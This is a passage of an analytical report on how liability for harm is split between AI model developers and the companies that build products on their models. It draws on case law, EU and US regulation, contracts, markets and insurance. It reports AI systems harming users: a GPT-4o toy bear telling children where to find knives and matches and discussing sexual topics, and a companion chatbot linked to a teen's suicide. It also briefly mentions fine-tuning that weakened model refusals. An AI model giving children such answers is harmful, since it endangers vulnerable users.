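Developers cover copyright claims but not injuries, probably partly because copyright risk comes largely from the training data, which the developer chose and the customer can't inspect. The developer can also prevent infringement at the lowest cost, and the risk is much the same in every product, whereas an injury often depends on what the builder made. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the developer is also best placed to fix a model that tends to encourage a suicidal user, and the standard indemnities don't cover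 that. Developers were also competing in 2023 for customers who were worried about copyright lawsuits.

### Indemnities with conditions

The conditions on these indemnities are more relevant to safety than the indemnities themselves. ConductAtlas lists six situations in which OpenAI's indemnity does not apply, including when the customer modifies the output, has no right to use the input or disables safety features, so a builder has to leave those features on to stay covered.

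One of these conditions could discourage safety work. Under a literal reading of the exclusion for modified output, a builder could lose its protection by rewriting the model's answers, even to make them safer.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, comes closest to the conditional indemnity in the invented example. To keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims, a business that builds on these models must follow a published list of precautions. It must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test its own product for copied material, deal with any serious problem it finds, and keep a report of the tests that Microsoft can check if someone sues. The builder pays for the tests and gets valuable legal protection in return.

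The same arrangement could work for losses unrelated to copyright. For example, a developer could promise to cover part of the loss from misdirected refunds if the builder had tested for hidden instructions and required a human to approve large payments. The developer would need a better idea of how often such losses happen, and insurers may work that out before developers do.

Most other safety duties in the developers' terms have no reward attached. If a builder breaks the usage policy, the developer can cut it off, as OpenAI did to the toymaker FoloToy in 2025. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access without owing it anything, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Google has similar power over handset makers, but an AI developer's threat is more believable because it loses almost nothing by dropping one small builder. However, Google's licence set numerical requirements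 and deadlines, and phones must pass tests before they go on sale. An AI builder can usually launch without passing a test first, and the developer may discover a breach only after something has gone wrong.

Developers have also limited their liability for newer products. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply to its tool for generating voices. According to ConductAtlas, since September 2026 users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, have had to give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and are liable for the agents' purchases. A user can reasonably set a spending limit but can't make the agent better at following it. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

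### How typical are these terms?

The most systematic count is from March 2025, by TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford. According to State of AI, an online compilation that reports the results, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17% of the contracts promised that the product would work as its documentation described.

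The large model developers are therefore more generous than most AI vendors, at least on copyright. The count shows only how many contracts have a given term, so a cap of ten years' fees would count the same as a cap of one month's. But it suggests that more than one contract in a supply chain can have a cap. If the agency buys a finished chatbot from a start-up, the start-up has probably capped what it owes the agency, and the model developer has capped what it owes the start-up.

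Large customers can negotiate instead of accepting standard terms. A bank that spends millions on a model can ask for a higher liability cap, a right to audit, or notice of safety incidents. Those contracts are private, so the published terms are probably weaker than what developers promise their biggest customers.

The little information that is public suggests that even these customers don't get everything. VendorBenchmark's *Enterprise AI contract terms benchmark*, a guide for corporate buyers, reports that vendors respond to the risk of false answers with disclaimers and leave the customer to check the output. The guide isn't a strong source. It also puts the typical threshold for copyright protection at $1 million in committed spending, while OpenAI's published terms give API customers that protection without mentioning a minimum. Those terms also override a customer's other agreement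 with OpenAI if the two conflict, so a customer that negotiates better terms has to make sure its contract takes precedence.

Negotiation also tends to help the firms that need it least. A bank has its own lawyers and testers and could survive a large loss, while a small start-up has to accept the standard terms. Many of the thousands of organisations that build on these models are probably more like the start-up.

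### Paying for prevention and moving the bill

Google's licence rewards prevention most directly, with permission to sell. It specifies the work, sets a deadline and a penalty, and applies even if nobody has been hurt. But it covers only known vulnerabilities, so it gives a handset maker little reason to look for new ones.

Car contracts mostly shift costs between carmaker and supplier after something has failed. They still encourage prevention because the supplier expects more business from the same carmaker, and because the carmaker sends engineers to watch the work. A small firm building on an AI model has neither kind of influence over the model's developer, since it can't offer large future orders or put an engineer in the developer's offices. Carmakers would probably get less safety work from their suppliers too if they had only the written contract to rely on.

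In AI, conditional copyright indemnities reward some prevention, but copyright infringement seldom injures anyone. For physical harm and lost money, the standard terms make the builder pay most of the costs and give the developer little financial reason to reduce them. The developer may still do so because it fears regulators and bad publicity, or because a safer model sells better.

The injured person is not a party to any of these agreements. A Bolt owner got a new battery because American law made GM provide a remedy, and would have had the same right if LG had refused to pay GM anything. The owner of an unpatched phone can't enforce Google's 90-day rule. A traveller who loses money because of the agency's chatbot claims from the agency, which can then recover at most a year's fees from the developer. If the agency can't pay the traveller, the cap stops it from getting more from the developer,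 which has much larger resources. The traveller may still be able to sue the developer directly, because two firms can't sign away the rights of someone who never agreed to their contract.

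## Who answers when someone is harmed: law and cases

A traveller who sues the model developer directly needs a legal rule that makes a supplier responsible for harm caused by another company's product. American courts have had such a rule for decades, but they developed it for products such as furnaces and factory presses.

### When a component maker is liable

The standard wording of the rule on component sellers comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges and scholars prepare and courts can adopt. The seller of a component is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused harm. Otherwise, an injured person has to seek compensation from the maker of the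 finished product.

Continental's dirty circuit boards would be a defect in the component itself. If a brake with no defect had malfunctioned because of how BMW connected it, Continental would be liable only if it had substantially helped to design the connection.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule and observed that every court to consider it had done the same. McArthur Davis worked at a Sharp microwave oven factory. He was reaching into a metal press to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light beam that stopped the line when something interrupted it. But the line's design put an unloading robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. Uber similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking because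 the two companies' equipment didn't work together.

The trial judge had ruled for Komatsu because the press was safe when it left Komatsu's factory. Another company, Orii, had drawn up the layout to Sharp's specifications, and it settled with Davis. The Tennessee court had to decide only what the law was. It reasoned, as other courts had, that if suppliers were liable for products they didn't design, each would need an expert in every customer's business to check decisions for which the customer is already responsible.

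A supplier isn't liable just because it knows the customer's plans. In an earlier case that the Tennessee court described, a worker fell into a pit around a furnace. The manufacturer had known how the employer planned to install the furnace, and a jury found for the worker. The judge overturned the verdict because the furnace worked properly and the employer had created the pit.

Substantial participation means more than giving technical advice or building a part to the buyer's specification. A supplier participates substantially if, for example, it helps change the product's design so that its component fits. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a copy of California's jury instruction, lists the same two routes to liability. Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine* reports that an Ohio appeals court applied the rule in 2014 to the seat maker Johnson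 Controls, which a back-seat passenger in a Chrysler had sued.

The rule suits a furnace better than an AI model. It is easy to test whether a furnace heats metal, but a model has no single purpose, so a court would struggle to say when the model itself is defective. A model is probably defective if, in every product that uses it, it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, but the case is much harder if the model gives unsafe answers only after a builder adds its own documents.

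The rule could also discourage some safety work. A developer that sells the same access to everyone is fairly safe from liability for a customer's design. But if its engineers help a bank redesign an assistant, the developer may become liable for the result, even though such joint work is often the only way to find faults between the layers. The exception for advice reduces the problem, but a cautious lawyer might still tell the engineers not to help.

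### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective because its characters imitated human mannerisms, it didn't check users' ages, and it gave users no way to exclude indecent content or report problems.

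Google didn't make the app, so Garcia's case against it depended on its history with Character Technologies, which the federal court in Florida set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start the company. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with computing power in exchange for debt that could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's model and hired the founders back.

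Character Technologies had both trained its own model and built the application. Garcia alleged that Google was a layer above it, because Google had invented and first built the underlying model. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services didn't make Google responsible for the company's product.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the rest of the case proceed. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the claim that Google was a component maker. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology and intellectual property to the app and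 provided the computing systems it ran on. The judge called this a "considerable level of involvement", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

A separate claim accused Google of aiding and abetting. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the evidence that Google knew of the danger included employees' concerns in 2021 that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google had investigated a risk and refused to release the product, and a court then treated the investigation as a sign of guilty knowledge. If that became settled law, companies would have a reason to write down fewer of their concerns.

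Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*, 2025).

### What the ruling settled

The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone produced evidence. At that stage, an American court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the plaintiff could then win. So the ruling means that a company that did what Garcia said Google did could be liable as a component maker. Garcia would still have had to prove that Google had done those things, that the app was defective, and that it had caused Setzer's death.

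The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech under the US Constitution, which left the question open. Some accounts overstate the ruling. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, written by lawyers for Setzer's parents, reports that she concluded the output is not speech.

Goldman, a law professor who criticised the ruling, feared that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products, even if it had been careful. Model developers might then stop selling access and offer only their own applications. That would be serious, but the ruling doesn't go that far. Google allegedly invented the model and tailored its cloud services to the company's needs. A developer whose customers sign up online and pay by the token is much less involved in any one product. Goldman is right, though,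 that the judge set no clear limit and that Google's evidence could have changed the result.

No court will now set that limit in this case. A filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants settled four other cases too, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. (Some later articles date the settlement to 2025.)

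The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much Google paid, if anything. Defendants settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is weak evidence that Google expected to lose. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. But a lawyer for any large model developer now has to consider that a similar claim could get as far as the exchange of internal documents, which is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins.

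### When the firm at fault cannot pay

Nine months after the settlement, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Car companies had faced the reverse problem in 2017, when their supplier was insolvent.

Takata, a Japanese first-tier supplier, made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a cheap explosive that can break down after years of heat and humidity. A damaged inflator may burst when the airbag opens and throw metal fragments at the driver. At least 28 people have died this way in the United States. The US recall covered about 67 million inflators in cars from some 20 makers.

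Takata had known about some of the problems. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data and agreed to pay $1 billion: $850 million for the carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine. It filed for bankruptcy that June. A competitor, Key Safety Systems, bought most of the business, excluding the ammonium nitrate inflators, for about $1.6 billion.

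The $850 million owed to the carmakers was far less than the recall cost. GM alone later set aside more than that. Carmakers had a legal duty to replace the inflators whether or not Takata could reimburse them. Seven of them also paid about $1.5 billion in total to settle claims from owners whose cars had lost value.

The carmakers could have protected themselves better. The New York Times reported in 2016 that GM had asked another supplier, Autoliv, in the late 1990s to match the price of Takata's inflators. Autoliv's scientists examined the design, judged ammonium nitrate too dangerous and refused. The carmakers had their own engineers, who could have found the danger the same way, but they bought the cheaper part and relied on test reports that turned out to be false. Ten carmakers jointly hired a rocket company, Orbital ATK, to find out why the inflators burst, but only after the recalls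 had begun. In 2016 it identified the cause as a combination of ammonium nitrate, humidity and faulty assembly.

Takata still had customers when its liabilities destroyed the business, but Character.AI's problems were at least as much commercial as legal. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million. To save money, it had stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting ones that anyone can download, so by the end it was an ordinary application builder. The company said legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but it would probably have run out of money even without them.

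The lawsuits made Character.ai hard to sell. A bank approached about 28 possible buyers and received one offer, which the company couldn't use. The feedback was that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Buyers evidently thought they might have to pay for past harm.

Bankruptcy law can let a buyer acquire a company's assets without its past liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In November, Smirks and Pangs signed a purchase contract that depended on the court finding that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier conversations, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, partly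 because the deal placed no requirements on the buyer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs had offered $10 million but won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. Character.AI promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the new owner. A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

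If the judge approves them on those terms, anyone with an unsettled claim over past harm will mostly have to share what is left of about $52 million with the other creditors. Google had agreed to pay 50 times as much two years earlier, but press reports at the time suggested that much of that money went to the company's shareholders, so it was no longer available for such claims.

### Does the bill pass to whoever can still pay?

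The cost of a harm moves to a firm at another layer only if the law gives someone a claim against that firm. In the Takata case, a statute made the carmakers fix the cars without anyone having to prove they were at fault, so the cost moved from the supplier to the carmakers. No equivalent statute makes Google repair Character.AI or compensate its users. A new plaintiff would have to prove that Google was a component maker or had aided Character.AI, and could cite one early ruling that no other court has to follow. If the claim fails, the cost stays with the person who was harmed.

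Requiring the other firm to cover any damages an insolvent firm cannot pay would not always solve this, because the effect on prevention depends on how much the insolvent firm can pay. Suppose the integrator in the invented example is liable for the whole €100 million but owns only €50 million, and the law makes the core vendor pay the rest. Each firm then faces half of the loss, so neither runs its checks.

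The vendor runs its checks only if it would have to cover at least about €57 million, which happens only when the integrator owns less than about €43 million. So the rule makes the vendor careful about start-ups, but may do little when the customer is a medium-sized company that can pay about half.

The vendor could protect itself in ways the example leaves out, such as selling only to builders with insurance, requiring tests before launch, or charging risky customers more. All of these would bring some of the carmakers' supervision into AI, but they could shut small builders out of the market, including careful ones. A core vendor can also cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy.

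### A teddy bear that discussed knives

FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual fetishes in detail and brought up new ones itself. The toys' safeguards usually worked in short conversations but weakened in longer ones, such as a child might have with a favourite toy.

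OpenAI trained and tested the model, and FoloToy gave the bear its instructions and character. It isn't public how thoroughly FoloToy tested long conversations before launch, but the failures were easy enough for a consumer group to find in ordinary play.

OpenAI then said it had suspended the developer for breaking its policies, which forbid any use that endangers or sexualises children. FoloToy stopped sales and announced a safety audit. Its marketing director told The Register that it was suspending the affected product, but the company later told PIRG that it had suspended all its products. It may have widened its decision between the two statements.

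The bear was back on sale by the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review, testing and stronger safeguards. It carried out the audit itself and didn't publish results that a parent could check. A week is also a short time to test a toy whose worst answers came late in conversations.

It is less clear which model the bear used after its return. Futurism reported that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, and found that the settings on the toymaker's site offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. This is fairly good evidence of what the toy ran on, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had agreed to or checked first. A toymaker can also get access to a model through a reseller. That December, PIRG tested a talking rabbit whose maker said it used an OpenAI model, but OpenAI said the maker was not a direct customer.

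In 2026 PIRG tested how developers screen their customers by applying for access to several companies' models as an invented AI toy company. It reported that Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI asked no substantive questions about the product, while Anthropic asked whether people under 18 would use it. A careless toymaker could easily lie on an application form, so even a detailed form might not keep it out. But the toymaker would have to state what it was making, and the developer could then watch that customer more closely. The main developers also restrict young children's use of their own chatbots, so they already recognise the risk in the product they build themselves.

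The suspension worked quickly, without anyone going to court. But it came after the bear was in children's homes and an organisation outside the supply chain had paid for the test. OpenAI could have demanded that test before launch and lost little by not doing so.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of each layer

The EU has tried to set duties in advance for each layer. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, so the duties now start at different times.

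| Firm | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation for regulators and builders, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also testing, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | The same |
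| Firm that changes a model substantially | The same duties as a developer, but only for its changes | The same |
| Provider of a chatbot | Making sure people know they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight and monitoring after sale | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
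| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee it and reporting problems | The same |

A model counts as having systemic risk if it is among the most capable. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

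The Commission's guidelines suggest that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if it trains the model further with more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the firm would need more than 10²⁵, which would cost millions of euros. Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals with a small fraction of that computing power, so the threshold is a poor guide to how a change affects safety. A firm below the threshold still has the duties of a system provider, but these are light for an ordinary chatbot.

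A builder can also become responsible for a high-risk system without training a model. If a travel agency used its chatbot to screen job applicants, it would generally become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. The original provider would then have to cooperate with the agency and give it information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. This gives original providers a reason to list forbidden uses, which costs them much less than testing their systems for those uses.

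For now, the heaviest duties in force fall on the developers of the largest models, and builders in high-risk fields have at least another year before theirs take effect. Starting with developers has one advantage, because in Laufer and colleagues' model a minimum safety standard for the developer never backfires, while one for the builder alone sometimes does. But documents about a model don't test the finished product, and much can go wrong after the model leaves the developer, as it did with a talking toy bear. Whether such a toy will count as high-risk depends partly on whether toy law requires an outside body to assess it.

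### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so an injured person has to seek compensation under a different law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. The main EU law for these claims is now the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

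The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It was unclear whether the old rules, from 1985, covered software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The maker of the finished product is liable for the whole product. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective, made the product defective and was added under the control of the product's maker. A component can be intangible, so an AI model that a builder connects to its product will probably count as one. When two firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the firms then divide the cost between themselves. If the model itself was defective, the injured person could therefore still claim from its maker after the builder went bankrupt. No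 contract can limit what the firms owe the injured person.

Under the directive, a component maker can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the product's manufacturer. A model developer that blames the builder's design therefore has to prove it. The American rule is similar, but the burden is generally on the plaintiff to show that the supplier took a substantial part in the integration.

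Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can do the same when the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult. This matters for AI because the builder and the developer each hold only part of the records. Developers that keep good records of their tests will find it easier to answer such a claim, which gives them a modest reason to do the tests.

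A firm remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from its updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A handset maker that leaves a known security flaw unfixed for months could be liable for destroyed personal data, though the owner would have to link the loss to the flaw. A firm that makes substantial changes to a product, outside the original maker's control, becomes liable as the product's manufacturer.

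The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost data, so it would cover a child harmed by a toy's advice. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer, and if there is no importer, from the maker's representative or the warehouse company that shipped the toy. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a traveller whose refund went to a stranger would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, and would normally claim from the agency.

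### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law that divides these duties, so states have written their own. The most ambitious, Colorado's 2024 AI law, covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give deployers the information they needed. Deployers were to assess the system's effects and tell people when it was being used. Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new law still makes developers responsible for documenting the system and deployers responsible for dealing with the people it affects.

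Other states have separate laws that place different duties on model developers and on the companies that build products with their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest model developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules from January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to check what a toymaker does with its model.

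California's SB 243 instead regulates whoever offers a companion chatbot to the public, which in Character.AI's case means the app's owner. That firm must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and must remind minors to take breaks. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to Bot Mutiny, chatbot safety laws will also take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut in January 2027.

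Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that another company was at fault. For example, a developer sued over a toy could blame the toymaker's instructions, while the toymaker could blame the developer's model. The court would then have to work out which of them could have prevented the harm.

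## Does the market reward the layer that invests?

A court can decide who should have prevented a harm only after it has happened. A firm may invest in safety earlier, without any legal duty, if safety brings it more customers, a higher share price or cheaper insurance. But customers, investors and insurers can reward careful work only if they can tell it from careless work.

### Seven years of phone updates

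Phone makers compete openly on how long they provide security updates. Fairphone, a small Dutch maker, promised at least eight years of support for a phone it launched in August 2023. Google promised seven years for the Pixel 8 that October, and Samsung matched this with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, up from five years for its previous best phones.

This may be a market rewarding safety, but neither survey answers nor phone prices establish that. Dark Reading's *Longer Support Periods Raise the Bar for Mobile Security* presented Google's promise as a challenge to other makers, and cited a survey of 1,578 people in 13 countries, by the research firm Omdia, that found demand for longer support. People can say they want longer support without being willing to pay for it. In the United States the Pixel 8 cost $100 more than the Pixel 7, while the basic Galaxy S24 cost the same as the phone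 it replaced, but both phones had many other changes, so these prices don't show how much buyers would pay for longer support.

*Security Update Labels* (2020) comes closer to measuring what security support is worth. Morgner, Mai and colleagues asked 1,466 people to choose between smart devices with different prices, features and update promises. The guaranteed update period accounted for 8% to 35% of their choices, depending on how risky they thought the type of product was. The speed of security fixes accounted for another 7% to 25%. The purchases were hypothetical, and the labels gave information that shops seldom display. In another experiment, app users were less willing to pay for security than for features that made an app easier to use. Blythe, Johnson and Manning note in *What is security worth to consumers?* (2020) that manufacturers develop most internet-connected devices without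 security in mind, which suggests that the reward in real shops is small.

People may also want long support simply to keep their phones longer. The British consumer group Which? found that a third of its members had kept their last phone for more than four years, although some brands provided security updates for little more than two. In a YouGov survey, 19% of British consumers wanted to use a phone for more than five years. So the seven-year promise probably appeals mostly to a minority of buyers, partly because it lets them use the phone for longer.

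The law may also have contributed. The EU adopted ecodesign rules on phone updates in June 2023, four months before Google's promise, so Google and Samsung were partly advertising updates they would soon have to provide in Europe anyway.

The promise also covers only how many years updates continue, not how quickly they arrive. Fixes took an average of 62 days to reach Samsung's older phones, which were on twice-yearly support, and Samsung could be that slow and still keep its seven-year promise. Buyers can compare years of support on a product page, but few will ever see how long a patch is delayed.

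Phone buyers therefore reward the integrator, but mainly for the part of its safety work that it can advertise. They also put some pressure on the core vendors. In February 2025 Google and the chip company Qualcomm announced that they would support phones with Qualcomm's newest chips for up to eight years, which makes it easier for every handset maker that buys those chips to promise long support.

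### What business customers ask AI vendors to prove

Businesses have more reason than phone buyers to investigate a supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. A vendor that could prove its product was reliable should therefore sell more.

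There is less evidence that customers choose suppliers this way. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy in choosing a model. Security in such surveys usually includes protecting the customer's own data, which is different from preventing a chatbot from harming its users. No public procurement record shows a large number of buyers paying extra for a model or application because it did better in safety tests.

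The certificates that customers can ask for differ greatly in what they prove. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks deal with hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. ISO 42001 doesn't mention them, and requires an organisation only to define and document its own checks. The US government's voluntary framework names the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI, a certification scheme focused on cybersecurity, has a general requirement to check outputs. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, and the product must pass tests by an outside firm, with new tests every quarter.

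Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote AIUC-1 and sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. But readers can easily confirm the difference in the standards. A travel agency that asks a chatbot vendor for an ISO 42001 certificate learns that the vendor has a process for managing AI, but not how often the chatbot makes up a refund policy.

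AIUC-1 applies to products built on language models and has no controls for the companies that supply the models. A builder can earn the certificate by testing its own product, and may gain customers as a result. This supports the integrator view if customers ask for such a demanding certificate. The compliance standards recorded in the AI Agent Index suggest that most customers still ask about data security instead.

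### What happens to share prices after a recall

Investors could punish a company for a dangerous product even if customers kept buying it. Researchers measure this with event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the overall market's movement.

*The effects of regulatory investigation, supplier defect, and product age* (Astvansh and Eshghi, 2023) covers 612 American recalls by 14 carmakers from 2009 to 2019. The carmaker's shares fell by an average of 0.22%, or about $81 million in market value for the average company. Investors reacted the same way whether the carmaker or a supplier had made the faulty part.

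That last result supports the integrator view, because a carmaker can't protect its share price by blaming a supplier. The $81 million fall is less impressive, because a share price should reflect every cost that investors expect, including repairs and lawsuits, so the fall isn't a penalty on top of the recall bill. In *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan found no statistically significant average fall in share price across 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016.

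Suppliers lose value too, even when they have done nothing wrong. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each between 2010 and 2016, excluding recalls that the press or the regulator attributed to a supplier's part, such as Takata's airbags. It matches the 11 carmakers with 46 listed suppliers, giving 896 pairs of a supplier and a recall. On the day of the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 0.40%.

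The fall was larger for suppliers that earned more of their revenue from the carmaker. Investors apparently expected the carmaker to sell fewer cars and therefore buy fewer parts. A supplier thus has a financial interest in the safety of the whole car, which might encourage it to warn a carmaker about a problem outside its own part. But a careful supplier and a careless one with the same customers would suffer the same fall, so the fall doesn't reward a supplier for its own safety work. The 896 pairs also come from only 27 recalls, and many suppliers share the same customers, so the pairs provide less evidence than 896 independent cases would.

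Pupovac and colleagues excluded cases like BMW's brake recall. When BMW announced the extra costs in September 2024, its shares and Continental's both fell by roughly a tenth in a day. Continental lost about €1 billion in market value, well above the €350 million that its former automotive arm later agreed to pay BMW. BMW's fall is harder to interpret, because the company cut its profit forecast that day and blamed weak demand in China as well as the recall. The reaction still shows that investors can punish a supplier heavily when they know its part is at fault.

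If a carmaker's share price falls when it announces a recall, its managers may be tempted to delay the announcement. University of Notre Dame research found that carmakers, consciously or not, time recalls to limit the fall, according to a university press release reprinted in *Auto News* by the law firm Hagens Berman. After one company announces a recall, others tend to follow in a cluster, because each attracts less attention when its competitors are announcing recalls too. In these cases the market rewards carmakers for timing their recalls well, and drivers wait longer for repairs.

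AI has no comparable set of studies, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have had no publicly traded shares. The best-known stock market reaction to an AI mistake came in February 2023, when Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a factual error about a telescope. The error hurt nobody, and investors were mostly worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the loss reflected damage to Google's reputation.

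### Insurers and the firms they can reach

An insurer has a stronger reason than an investor to study how a firm works, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. Until recently, most insurers didn't ask about AI. General liability policies, which cover a business that injures someone or damages property, paid for harm involving AI because they didn't exclude it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

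In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A toymaker with this exclusion would have no general liability cover if its talking bear told a child how to light a match and the child was burned. Lyons expects disputes about how broadly the exclusion applies, since many companies use AI somewhere in designing or selling their products.

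Some insurers have written exclusions of their own. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. In Carrier Management (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure".

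The change is far from complete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, though this could change quickly if exclusions spread. Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI.

Insurance doesn't reward safety work when a policy doesn't mention AI or excludes it. An insurer that doesn't ask about AI charges careful and careless builders the same, and an exclusion leaves both without cover. An exclusion can still make a company more careful if it is rich enough to pay for its own accidents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help build an insurance market that would encourage AI adoption.

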